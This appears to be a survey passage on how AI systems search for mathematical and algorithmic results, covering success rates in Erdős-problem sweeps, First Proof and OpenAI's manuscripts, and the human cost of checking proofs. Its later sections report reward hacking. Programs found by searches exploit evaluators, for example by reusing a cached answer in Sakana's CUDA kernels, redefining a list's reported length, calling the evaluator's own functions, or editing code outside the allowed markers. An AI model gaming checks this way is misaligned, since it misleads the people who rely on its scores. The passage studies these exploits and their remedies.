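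With the older provers, results from many samples can be compared with results from one, where the model writes a single proof and gets no feedback. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved about 151 miniF2F problems (61.9%) with one sample and 217 with 8,192. A single-sample test would have missed, on average, about 66 problems that the model could solve. About six of those took more than 1,024 samples, which suggests that the model succeeds on them roughly once in several thousand attempts.

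Many failed attempts can also be a poor guide to whether another system or model will succeed. h1 with Claude Opus 4.7 failed to prove a theorem in group theory in eleven attempts, which took 255 hours and cost $6,000 in total. MerLean, a system that divides proofs into parts, proved the theorem with the same model in just over three hours. h1 later proved it with GPT-5.6 Sol, without any change to its loop.

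## Sweeps over hundreds or thousands of open problems

The searches described so far mostly made many attempts at a few problems. Since late 2025, AI developers have also run models through long lists of open problems, often with one attempt at each. AlphaProof Nexus's sweep covered 353 Erdős problems, and others have covered 700 and about 4,000 problems. Most of the problems stay unsolved, so success is rare per problem, though not necessarily per sample.

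### Success per problem and success per sample

A sweep's success rate is the share of its problems that the system solves, so it depends on the list of problems as well as on the model. If a model always solves the same 10 problems on a list of 100 and no others, its success rate is 10%. Adding 900 problems that it can't solve lowers the rate to 1%, although the model hasn't changed.

The single-sample success rate is 100% on ten of these problems and zero on the rest, so the 1% average is not the rate for any of them. Even a sweep that draws one sample per problem estimates only the average over its list. Estimating the rate for a single problem requires sampling it repeatedly, which few sweeps do.

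*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, September 2026) gives some idea of both rates. The benchmark tested five models on 68 conjectures that Bloom, who runs erdosproblems.com, had picked as the most difficult and interesting Erdős problems still open. Each model had one attempt, with a budget of $300, to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra settled two (3%), and the other four models settled none. The researchers then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets or a different setup.

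| Erdős problem | Settled within $300 in the first run | Successes in all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | yes | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | yes | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | no | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | no | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | no | 1 of 3 |
| 56 others | no | 0 of 172 |

The model solved 3% of the problems, but it succeeded in all eight further attempts at the two it had solved. Its success rate per attempt on those two is therefore probably above two thirds. The low score in this sweep mainly reflects how many of the problems were too hard for the model.

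A single attempt at problem 548 or 571, by contrast, would usually have failed. The other 56 problems may include more like these. The 172 failures on that group suggest an average success rate below 2%, but three attempts at a problem with a one-in-three chance of success would still all fail 30% of the time. Looking for such problems is expensive. The first run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution, while all the attempts together cost more than $220,000 for five solutions, or about $44,000 each.

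Each attempt was a session of up to several days in which the model wrote code, read Lean's errors and revised its work, so even these success rates are not strictly per sample. In FunSearch, by comparison, one sample was one short function.

### Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems

Google DeepMind's Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary language, so Lean can't check them. One part of the system generates a proof and another part, also a language model, looks for errors. If the proof doesn't pass, Aletheia revises it or reports that it has found no solution. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran it on 700 conjectures that Bloom's database listed as open.

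| Stage | Problems left | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 700 | 100% |
| Passed Aletheia's own verifier | 212 | 30% |
| Passed a first human check | 27 | 3.9% |
| Correct and answered the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |

The researchers graded 200 of the 212 candidates. They found 137 (68.5%) fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. But 50 of those 63 answered a version of the question that Erdős can't have meant, often one with a trivial answer. The remaining 13, or 6.5% of the 200, were correct in a meaningful sense.

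Feng and colleagues report that, of the 13 problems, Aletheia found new solutions to four, independently found solutions to another four that had already been published, and located existing solutions in the literature for the other five. The abstract instead lists five seemingly new solutions and eight that were already in the literature, and it had counted one more as new until the team discovered an earlier solution to problem 935. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, gives the number of new solutions as four.

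Aletheia's success rate is 0.6% counting only new solutions, 1.1% counting all the problems it solved itself, and 1.9% counting all useful answers. These rates don't measure the chance that a single sample contains a correct proof, because Aletheia can generate and revise several proofs for one problem, and the list contained an unknown number of problems that were false, badly worded or already solved.

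Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems they resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. There have been similar cases with other models. Liu notes that Erdős problem 397, which GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January 2026, had already appeared in China's selection test for the 2012 Mathematical Olympiad. Feng and colleagues also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without identifying or citing the source.

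A proof checker would have removed the 137 flawed proofs but not these other difficulties. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Solvers to Research* that a checked proof doesn't establish that the formal statement matches the intended problem or that the result is new. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the nine statements that AlphaProof Nexus proved in Lean belong to seven Erdős problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved.

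### First Proof

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) instead posed ten questions from the research of eleven mathematicians, who had already answered them. Most were lemmas, which are intermediate steps towards larger theorems. Each had a proof of about five pages or less that had never appeared online. The mathematicians posted the answers in encrypted form and released them on February 13, 2026, eight days after the questions.

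The mathematicians had tried about 20 candidate questions on leading public models, partly to find the limits of what the models could solve. They deliberately asked each question only once, and even the best systems struggled with many of the final ten. The mathematicians expected that further interaction would produce better answers.

Google DeepMind entered two versions of Aletheia in First Proof, called A and B and built on different Gemini models. For *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (2026), Feng, Jung and colleagues asked at least two mathematicians to judge the answers to each problem. OpenAI attempted all ten problems with a model it was still training, and assessed its own answers in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) after feedback from experts.

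| Problem | Aletheia A | Aletheia B | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | correct | correct | wrong |
| 4 | no answer | no answer | probably correct |
| 5 | correct | misread the question | probably correct |
| 6 | no answer | no answer | probably correct |
| 7 | seriously flawed | correct | uncertain |
| 8 | inadequate | correct (5 of 7 experts) | uncertain |
| 9 | correct | correct | probably correct |
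| 10 | correct | correct | probably correct |
| 1 and 3 | no answer | no answer | uncertain |

Aletheia A solved four problems and Aletheia B five, but together they solved six. OpenAI's five probable successes include two problems that neither version of Aletheia answered, which brings the total to eight. Judging AI by the organisers' one-attempt tests would have underestimated what these systems could do within the same week, although the companies' systems were also stronger and used more computing. Aletheia used about ten times as much computing on problem 7 as on any previous problem.

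The experts disagreed about problem 8 mostly because they had different standards for completeness. None of the seven found an error, but two thought the argument left out too much detail.

The two companies also gave their models different amounts of help. Nobody intervened while Aletheia was writing its proofs, although the team used its own expertise to choose between the two versions' answers. OpenAI's researchers sometimes suggested strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts, and asked the model to expand parts of proofs after expert feedback. For some problems, they picked the best of several attempts. The model also improved during the week. It solved problems 9 and 10 first, then problem 6, and problem 4 two days later. OpenAI's result therefore doesn't provide a single-sample success rate, and the company conceded that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation.

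Later rounds had stricter rules. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), the organisers ran and graded four systems themselves: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems that university teams had built around public models. At least one system solved 7 of the 10 new problems to a passing standard. In the third batch, in October 2026, each system had one attempt per problem and 24 hours. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven by itself and ProofCouncil solved nine. The problems differ from batch to batch, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. But in February the best public models struggled to answer research questions of this kind in one attempt, and by October a public model usually could.

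### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, attributes the results to an unreleased internal frontier model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

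*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the manuscripts completely solve 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, and settle special cases of another 27%. The complete solutions therefore make up about 6% of the 4,000 problems. The results cover 90 of the 500 open problems in mathematics that AI ranked as most important.

Leech and colleagues also found that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean. The others depend on readers to find mistakes, and the first mistake was found within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on, and that OpenAI withdrew all three. Another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics.

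They estimate that each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, or very roughly $100 to $1,000. If each failed problem cost as much as a successful one, the whole sweep cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. Failures may well have cost more, since a model that finds no proof tends to keep working until it reaches a limit.

This estimate is possible only because OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried. Two months earlier, it had published ten results without giving that number. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed for the solutions at roughly $2,000, apparently in total. Willison (2026), a software developer, read this as the price of each solution and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent similar amounts on without solving them.

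In his 2026 lecture *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao presented the claim that AI can do research mathematics as a template with blanks for the tools, expense, human supervision, tasks, success rate and quality of the results. Adamczewski and Bloom quote him as saying, "Successes are announced and failures are not."

A report of the success rate also needs to describe the list of problems. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's 9% is well below the 45% in one of its earlier announcements. It is also about three times GPT-6 Astra's 3% on Bloom's 68 conjectures. These figures can't be used to rank the models, because each comes from a different set of problems.

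### The human cost of checking

The mathematician Daniel Litt's February 2026 essay *Mathematics in the Library of Babel* discusses the burden of checking plausible text. The title refers to a Jorge Luis Borges story about a library that holds every possible book. The library therefore contains every correct proof, but also countless texts that look like proofs and aren't, and a reader can tell them apart only by working through them.

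Scientific American reported that most of the public's submissions to First Proof's first batch of problems were "very convincing nonsense". A language model's proof can use the right terminology and cite real theorems but still fail because of one wrong line. For example, Aletheia A's answer to problem 7 passed the system's own checks even though it relied on a rule about Euler characteristics that holds only for sufficiently finite spaces.

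For the second batch, the organisers recruited thirty expert referees to review 39 proofs, with two or three referees per proof. According to Scientific American, the referees met at Harvard for two days and were paid for what Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called "a painful, thankless task". If all thirty attended both days, each proof took about a day and a half of expert time. Grading each new system that enters takes the same effort again.

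| Sweep | Problems | Who or what checked the answers | Left for people to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia on Erdős problems | 700 | Aletheia's verifier, then mathematicians | 212 proofs |
| First Proof, second batch | 10 | paid referees | 39 proofs |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 | Lean for 42% of the results | about 216 results |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | Lean | problem statements only |

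At the First Proof rate, reading the roughly 216 OpenAI results that had no complete Lean proof would take more than 300 days of expert time. Carefully reading many of these results probably costs more than the computing that produced them.

Aletheia's sweep was laborious in a different way, because so few of its 212 candidates were useful. They yielded four new solutions, or one for every 53 candidates. If a first reading takes an hour, mathematicians spent more than 50 hours reading for each new solution, not counting the time spent searching the literature for earlier solutions.

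Lean removes most of this work, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Nobody had yet done so for OpenAI's Lean proofs when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release. Comparing statements is usually much quicker than reading proofs. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom reviewed the 18 newly formalized statements in advance, so the 66 failed attempts in GPT-6 Astra's first run cost money but took none of a mathematician's time.

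Models can also do part of the proof checking. Liu describes OSVerify, a system in which one agent proposes errors in a proof and another tries to confirm them. In each of 11 OpenAI preprints, it found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had overlooked. A related system, Rethlas, has one agent write a proof and another referee it. Using GPT-5.5, it took 44 minutes to prove an algebra result for which GPT-5.5 Pro alone had given a wrong proof. Liu helped develop some of these systems, and these are selected cases rather than a test on a fixed list. Aletheia also used a model as its verifier, and more than two thirds of the graded proofs that the verifier accepted were wrong.

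### From millions of samples to one prompt

FunSearch may have used only 10 to 200 times as many tokens per result as OpenAI's model, although it needed about two million programs to find one large admissible set and OpenAI's model typically received one prompt per problem. Leech and colleagues' estimate of three hours corresponds to very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens per result for OpenAI's model. FunSearch's two million programs would total 200 million tokens if they averaged 100 tokens each.

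Much of the trial and error has therefore moved inside a single sample. FunSearch's model wrote each function in one go, whereas a model that works for three hours can try an approach and start again if it fails, within its answer to one prompt. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't count the ideas the model discarded.

The cost of a success may not have changed much, since the estimated $2,000 to $3,500 for FunSearch's full admissible set falls within the range for OpenAI's sweep once failures are included. But FunSearch needed a human-written skeleton and a way to score candidates, while OpenAI's model could start from the statement of the problem. Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results (21%) are counterexamples, and most of the others are general proofs, for which no such score exists.

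Better models account for much of this change. On FrontierMath Erdős, all five models had the same tools and budget, and only the newest settled any of the problems. People still chose the problems. Abouzaid and colleagues point out that their questions test only the last and best-defined stage of research, after someone has worked out what to ask. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Litt, who finds that discovering the right statement of a key lemma is often much harder than proving it.

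The check is also slower now, which limits how rare success can be. FunSearch could discard nearly two million programs because a computer scored each one quickly. If an expert needs a day and a half to check a proof and one proof in a thousand is right, each success takes an average of 1,500 days of reading, compared with three days if half the proofs are right.

For this reason, some newer systems give no answer when their confidence is low. Aletheia left four of the first ten First Proof questions unanswered, and Feng and colleagues suspect that many mathematicians would accept fewer solutions if they were more reliable. The third batch of First Proof used scores from −1 to 1, with zero for a problem left blank, so a blank could score higher than a bad proof. A system called Siege, built on Claude Opus 5.5, submitted only five proofs, and three of them were correct.

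## Searches that exploited their own evaluators

A search keeps whatever its evaluator scores highly, even when that isn't what the designers wanted. An evaluator exploit, also called reward hacking, is a candidate that scores well through a flaw in the evaluator without solving the intended problem. A small flaw does more damage when real solutions are rarer.

### The share of accepted candidates that are real

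Suppose each sample is a real solution with probability p, and the evaluator accepts all real solutions. It also wrongly accepts a fraction f of the other samples, which is its false acceptance rate. Among N samples, it accepts on average Np real solutions and N(1 − p)f false ones. The share of accepted candidates that are real is therefore

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If 1 in 10,000 samples is a real solution and 1 in 1,000 is a false one that the evaluator accepts, a million samples yield about 100 real solutions and 1,000 false ones, so only about 9% of the accepted candidates are real. Drawing more samples doesn't change this share, because both counts grow in proportion. Stopping at the first accepted candidate doesn't help either, because that candidate also has about a 9% chance of being real.

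| Success rate p | Real share if f = 1 in 1,000 | Real share if f = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.1% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 91.0% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50.0% | 99.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.1% | 90.9% |

The same evaluator can thus be reliable enough for a strong model and nearly useless for a weak one.

A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each check accepts 1 in 1,000 bad candidates and their errors are independent, only one bad candidate in a million passes both. When 1 in 10,000 candidates is good, adding the second check raises the share of accepted candidates that are good from 9% to 99%. Repeating the same check doesn't help against a candidate that exploits a fixed flaw in it, because that candidate passes every time.

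### Why the highest score can be the worst choice

The limit on a real solution's score may not apply to an exploit. When 26 circles are packed without overlap in a unit square, their total area, π times the sum of the squared radii, can't exceed 1. The sum of 26 numbers is at most √26 times the square root of the sum of their squares, so the score, which is the sum of the radii, can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. In one 2026 experiment on this problem, the evaluator recorded scores above 10^10.

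If an exploit outscores every real solution, drawing more samples makes the winner less trustworthy, because a single exploit is enough to win. If one sample in 10,000 is such an exploit, exploits will win 2% of searches with 200 samples, 55% of those with 8,000 and 95% of those with 30,000.

When Oved and colleagues re-ran the winning programs from their evolutionary searches, they found that the top program for scheduling 300 database transactions scheduled only three. The evaluator had given it 21,277 points, about five times what independent sampling achieved, while the best valid programs scored around 4,400. Only 3 of 120 runs ended with an exploit of this kind. But if each run has a 2.5% chance of producing one, someone who keeps the best of 40 runs has a 64% chance of keeping an exploit.

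Evolutionary search can also make exploits more common as it goes on, because it puts high-scoring programs back into the prompt. In the worst of these runs, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates reached that exploit's score.

### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

The best-known public case came in February 2025, when Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models and evolutionary search to write CUDA kernels, the small programs that run calculations on Nvidia's graphics processors. Sakana AI claimed that the kernels ran common machine learning operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch, a standard software library.

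Outside programmers tested the published kernels within about a day. One kernel, listed as 150 times as fast as the original, was actually about three times slower. The evaluator had apparently computed the correct answer first and left it in memory, so the new kernel could reuse it without doing the calculation. Sakana AI acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit that avoided the correctness check in a number of cases, along with other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company tightened the evaluator and said it would revise its results.

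The claimed speedups were large enough to be reason for suspicion, because engineers had already heavily optimised many of these operations. A hundredfold gain was more likely to come from a measurement error than from a real improvement.

### Gaps between test points and a redefined list

AlphaEvolve's users met the same problem in mathematics. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* calls it a "cheating phenomenon" and gives two main causes. One is that the evaluator tests some conditions only at selected points when they have to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function −sin²(100πx) passes because it is zero at all 101 test points, yet it is negative everywhere else. The evaluator doesn't penalize such functions, so a search can favor them if dipping below zero between the test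 points improves the score.

The other cause is an evaluator that relies on answers from a cheap, unreliable language model. A search for candidates that the model rates highly will also find ones it overrates.

Exploits were also a frequent problem for the 11 mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One of them reported a program that created its own type of list and "updated the meaning of length". In Python, a program can define a new kind of list and set the length it reports. AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluation function, but this program could exploit it without doing so, because an evaluator that relies on the reported length will record whatever number the program returns.

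### A missing slice

Some exploits are bugs that happen to score well. When a language model processes a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in a cache, which can take up more memory than the model itself. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, used OpenEvolve to search for programs that select which tokens to keep. The evaluator scored each program by how well a model did on long-text tests with the reduced cache.

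Two of four runs produced programs that scored 95.6, about the same as with the full cache, because both programs were keeping the full cache. They put the best k tokens at the end of a list but left out `[-k:]`, the code that selects the last k items, and so returned the whole list. The evaluator never checked whether the list fitted the memory budget. When Poudel and colleagues fixed the programs and tested them with 88% of the cache discarded, the scores fell to 68.2 and 27.0. The team's best policy scored 84.6.

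Nothing suggests that the model aimed for this result. Leaving out a slice is an ordinary programming mistake, and the search selected it because it raised the score.

The same mistake ruined a later run of 1,500 rounds. By round 1,073, the search had found a genuine policy that scored 90.7, close to the 91.2 of the team's best policy in that setting. At round 1,264, a program without the slice scored 95.6 and replaced it as the best program, and the search didn't keep the genuine one. The edit was outside the markers that showed which part of the code the model was allowed to change. OpenEvolve's default prompt didn't mention these markers, and the software didn't block edits outside them.

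### Two flaws in one CloudCast task

Searches in two separate studies produced different exploits on CloudCast, the task of planning cheap data transfers between cloud servers. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, a program written by Gemini 3.5 Flash searched the list of running functions for names containing "sim", "eval" or "runner". It then tried to use the evaluator's functions to test several plans and submit the best. The score on this task is 1/(1 + cost in dollars). Genuine programs scored at most about 0.01, which corresponds to a cost of about $99, while exploits typically scored above 0.015, which corresponds to a cost below $66.

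Oved and colleagues found a subtler flaw in the version they used. The evaluator took its prices from network data that the program submitted, and didn't check that data against the real network. A plan could deliver all the data and still be charged a fraction of its true cost. Of the 113 winning programs they could re-run, two had misstated their prices, and one of these was the best result for its search method. Removing it cut that method's lead over independent sampling from 8% to 5%.

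Running the program again doesn't expose this exploit, because the evaluator calculates the same false price each time. Oved and colleagues found it only by comparing the submitted network with the original.

### What a proof checker doesn't guard against

A proof checker such as Lean rules out most exploits of this kind, but it still accepts a correct proof of a mistranslated theorem. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 in Lean's natural numbers, which don't include negative numbers. A translation that overlooks this can be much easier to prove than the original problem, or it can be false.

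Searches over many problems tend to pick out translation errors that make a proof trivial. Suppose a list has 1,000 conjectures, 2% of them have such errors, and a system can prove 1% of the correctly translated ones. The system will prove about 10 of the intended conjectures and 20 mistranslated ones. The formula for accepted candidates applies here too, with problems in place of samples. More attempts at each problem won't remove the mistranslated ones.

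The checker may also have a bug that makes it accept a false proof. This should be rare, because Lean's kernel is small and many people rely on it, but millions of machine-written proofs test it more severely than ordinary use does. Running a finished proof through a second, independently written checker greatly reduces this risk, since both would need a bug that accepts the same false proof. A second checker doesn't help if the theorem was mistranslated, because both would accept a valid proof of the mistranslated version.

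### Resampling with imperfect tests

In *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that resampling can improve accuracy indefinitely only if the verifier is perfect. When the verifier is an imperfect set of software tests, drawing more samples doesn't make an accepted program more likely to be right.

A weaker model may therefore never catch up with a stronger one. If the weaker model succeeds 5% of the time and the tests accept 2% of its wrong programs, then 72% of its accepted programs are correct, however many it writes. A stronger model that is right 80% of the time on its first try does better without any tests. Stroebl and colleagues found that models that were less accurate on a single sample also had more false positives on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems.

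They also found that the best number of samples can be less than ten if a wrong answer is worse than no answer. This is because success rates differ between problems. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 50 problems and no chance on another 50, and the tests accept 2% of wrong programs. For each problem, the system submits the first program that passes. The last column of the table counts a wrong answer as minus one.

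| Maximum samples per problem | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 1.5 | 23.5 |
| 5 | 47.6 | 5.8 | 41.9 |
| 10 | 49.0 | 10.1 | 38.9 |
| 100 | 49.0 | 44.3 | 4.7 |

The system solves almost all the easy problems within a few samples. After that, it keeps sampling only on the problems it can't solve, so nearly every new answer the evaluator accepts is wrong.

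These results concern programs that passed by accident. In the later work on evolutionary search, exploits can spread because the search uses programs that pass to generate new ones. The false acceptance rate measured at the start of a run may therefore greatly underestimate the rate later in the run.

### Do stronger models find more exploits?

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, found more exploits when their system searched with a stronger model. The system, Vesper, uses coding agents to search for packings of 26 circles, and a second agent checks each program for exploits. In two versions of the experiment, the second agent flagged 7.8% and 16.6% of the programs by the stronger model, GPT-5.2-Codex, and none by the cheaper GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. In searches without the second agent, only the stronger model produced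 impossible scores.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents that use software tools, reports exploit rates from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Claude Opus 4.5 also had a higher success rate than DeepSeek-R1-Zero (88.5% compared with 81.2%), so its lack of exploits wasn't due to weaker performance.

Training may matter more than general ability. DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of only 0.6%, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such failures, treats this comparison as suggestive but doesn't conclude that larger models generally exploit evaluators more. The rates also depend on the task and on whether the model can see the evaluator's code.

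### Checking the result itself

Of the remedies, recomputing the score from the submitted object has the best record. The evaluators for the circle and Heilbronn problems check the submitted coordinates directly, and Oved and colleagues found no exploits among the 120 winning programs on either task. By contrast, on a task about serving requests to a language model, 22 of 120 winning programs failed a check that they had served enough requests. The evaluator had accepted programs that served as few as 2%.

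Such checks can take little compute, because the search has to re-run a program only when that program is about to become the new best. In Oved and colleagues' audit, this took about six re-runs per search instead of 200.

The checks also need to be exact when improvements are small. Hill Sampling's packing of 26 circles beat the previous best by less than a hundred-millionth. If an evaluator lets circles overlap by a millionth, each radius can grow by half a millionth, which adds 0.000013 to the sum of the radii, more than a thousand times that margin. Beck and colleagues therefore rechecked their record with no overlap allowed.

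Their check for the Erdős overlap problem is looser. It accepts a reported bound within about 0.0001 of the recomputed one, and a function whose integral is within 0.001 of the required value of 1. The search improved on AlphaEvolve's bound by only 0.000025. The result may well be right, but confirming such a small improvement requires stricter limits.

Beck and colleagues added more checks after they saw exploits on the problem of sums and differences of sets. The answer must now be an ordinary array of distinct whole numbers, all small enough to avoid errors in the computer's arithmetic. Requiring an ordinary array would also reject a custom list with a false length.

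### Held-out tests

Tests held out from the search can expose a program that works only on particular cases, but not an exploit that works on every case. Poudel and colleagues' evaluator included a held-out stage, and the program that kept the full cache passed it easily, because a full cache helps on any test. A new rule solved the problem by invalidating any program that doesn't keep the number of tokens it was asked to keep, whatever its score.

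More tests do help against ordinary mistakes. The AlphaCode team's extra tests, for example, greatly reduced the share of accepted programs that were wrong.

### Looking for flaws before the search

AlphaEvolve's interface includes a critique agent, a language model that reads the problem setup before a run and looks for known types of exploit. Google DeepMind's researchers wrote its instructions from their own experience. The mathematicians found it helpful, but exploits remained common, and one said that when a run seemed to be doing well, "it was cheating". *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* acknowledges that there is limited evidence that such tools work.

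This approach can prevent wasted runs, but only if somebody has seen a similar exploit before. The mathematicians also started with short runs, looked at the results and corrected the evaluator before starting a longer search. Problems were often quicker to spot in a picture of the construction than in code.

### A second agent that inspects the programs

Vesper's second agent inspects every scored program and keeps suspected exploits from becoming starting points for new programs. The table shows the versions of the experiment in which agents could not look up earlier attempts. Each row covers two runs with the same number of tokens.

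| Model writing the programs | Second agent | Highest recorded score | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | yes | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | no | above 10^10 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | yes | 2.62721 | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | no | 2.63586 | 2.63586 |

The second agent kept the impossible scores out, but it didn't lead to better packings. Ishibashi and colleagues write that it improved the stronger model's results, yet the best valid score was the same with and without it. When agents could look up earlier attempts, the score was lower with the second agent (2.63110 compared with 2.63599). With only two runs per version, this difference may be luck. The study also doesn't report how many of the flagged programs were actually exploits.

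For the versions without a second agent, Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3. This rule never discards a valid packing, because none can score more than 2.88. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* also discards CloudCast scores above 0.015, but that limit is based on the scores of earlier programs, so it would also discard a real breakthrough that scored above it. Neither rule can catch an exploit whose score falls within the limit.

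## The infinite monkeys objection and who gets the credit

Given unlimited time, a monkey hitting typewriter keys at random will almost certainly type any text, including any proof. On the day Google DeepMind announced FunSearch, a commenter on Slashdot's *Google DeepMind Uses LLM To Solve Unsolvable Math Problem* (2023) compared the system to "a million monkeys with a million typewriters" whose output somebody tests until something works.

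A short program could replace the monkeys by listing every possible text in order of length and running each one through Lean, a proof checker. With unlimited time, it would find a proof of any statement that has one in Lean, despite having no mathematical ability. If a perfect filter can get theorems even from this program, then the filter and the people who built it seem to have made the discovery, and it hardly matters where the candidates came from.

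### What the critics wrote

The most detailed criticism of this kind is Davis's review of FunSearch. He concludes that its success indicates "nothing about the LLM's knowledge of mathematics or reasoning abilities", because FunSearch didn't use either. If an AI with superhuman mathematical ability replaced the model, he argues, it would have no chance to use that ability, because it would never be told what the problem was. But he also distinguishes the model from the monkeys, writing that FunSearch reached good solutions with "astonishing speed" compared with random mutations.

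In *Sorry, but FunSearch probably isn't a milestone in scientific discovery*, Gary Marcus objected that the model "didn't solve the math problem on its own" and that people had to write new code for each problem. One of his readers compared FunSearch to stone soup, the fable in which the other ingredients provide all the flavour, and expected a random program generator to do as well. The FunSearch team had already tried something similar, but random mutations never found the full admissible set.

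Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist and prominent critic of language models, argues more broadly that the models only guess and something else has to check the guesses. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, cite FunSearch as an example of this arrangement. In their account, the checker guarantees that accepted answers are correct, but the system finds an answer only if the model can produce the relevant candidates.

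In a column for Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati also wrote that when people know the right answer and keep prompting until the model gives it, the credit "belongs squarely to the human in the loop". He compared this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's unconscious cues. Such cues can't explain FunSearch's 512-point cap set, because nobody knew that such a set existed.

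PPC Land's *large language models lack true reasoning capabilities researchers argue* quotes a stronger claim he made in April 2025, that true discoveries require going beyond "humanity's knowledge closure" and these models can't do that. If the closure contains everything that follows logically from what people know, it also contains every proof a human mathematician will ever find. If it contains only what people have already worked out, the new cap set and the proofs of open Erdős problems lie outside it.

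### Counting strings

Random typing is hopeless in practice. A short program might be 300 characters long, and 95 printable characters can form 95^300, or about 10^593, texts of that length. FunSearch needed around 10^6 samples. If only one text were correct, the chance of finding it among a million random texts would be about 10^-587.

That calculation underestimates the monkeys' chances, because many texts would work. Python ignores anything after a # sign on the same line. A working program of 100 characters can therefore end with a # and any 199 characters, which gives 95^199, or about 10^394, working texts. This is still only about one text in 10^200.

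The length of the shortest working program matters most, since each required character divides the chance of success by 95. A million random tries would get about three characters right (95^3 is 857,375). Typing `return` would take 735 billion tries on average.

The same arithmetic limits how much a filter can contribute. Picking the best of a million independent samples contributes about as much as supplying three correct characters. The rest has to come from the model, the prompt and the code people wrote around the model. An evolutionary search gets more from its evaluator because it uses the scores throughout the run.

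But beating monkeys that type at random shows little, because nobody who wanted a large cap set would search that way. A fair comparison is with a good search method that an expert designs by hand and runs with the same evaluator.

### Five searches on one open problem

*RadonBench* (Xu, De Loera and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model system with four other searches on an open problem in geometry. The problem concerns sets of points with whole-number coordinates. A set fails if it can be split into two groups whose convex hulls share a point with whole-number coordinates. A group's convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains all its points. Mathematicians know of sets that don't fail with 10 points in three dimensions and 20 points in four. The open question is whether such sets exist with 11 and 21 points.

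The score of a full-size set is the number of shared points over all possible splits, so a solution scores zero. The best scores were the same in three and four dimensions.

| Search | How it works | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive extension | Tries every position in a box for the last point, from 50 starting sets | 2 |
| Greedy local search | Moves one point by one step whenever this lowers the score, from 1,000 starts | 1 |
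| AlphaZero-style search | Trains a neural network to add points one at a time | 2 |
| PatternBoost | Trains a neural network on the best sets so far | one point short |
| AlphaEvolve-style search | A language model edits a program that proposes sets | 1 |

No search found a solution, and one may not exist. Greedy local search, which needs no machine learning, came as close as the language model. The greedy search scored 1 from 27 of its 1,000 starts in three dimensions and 25 in four.

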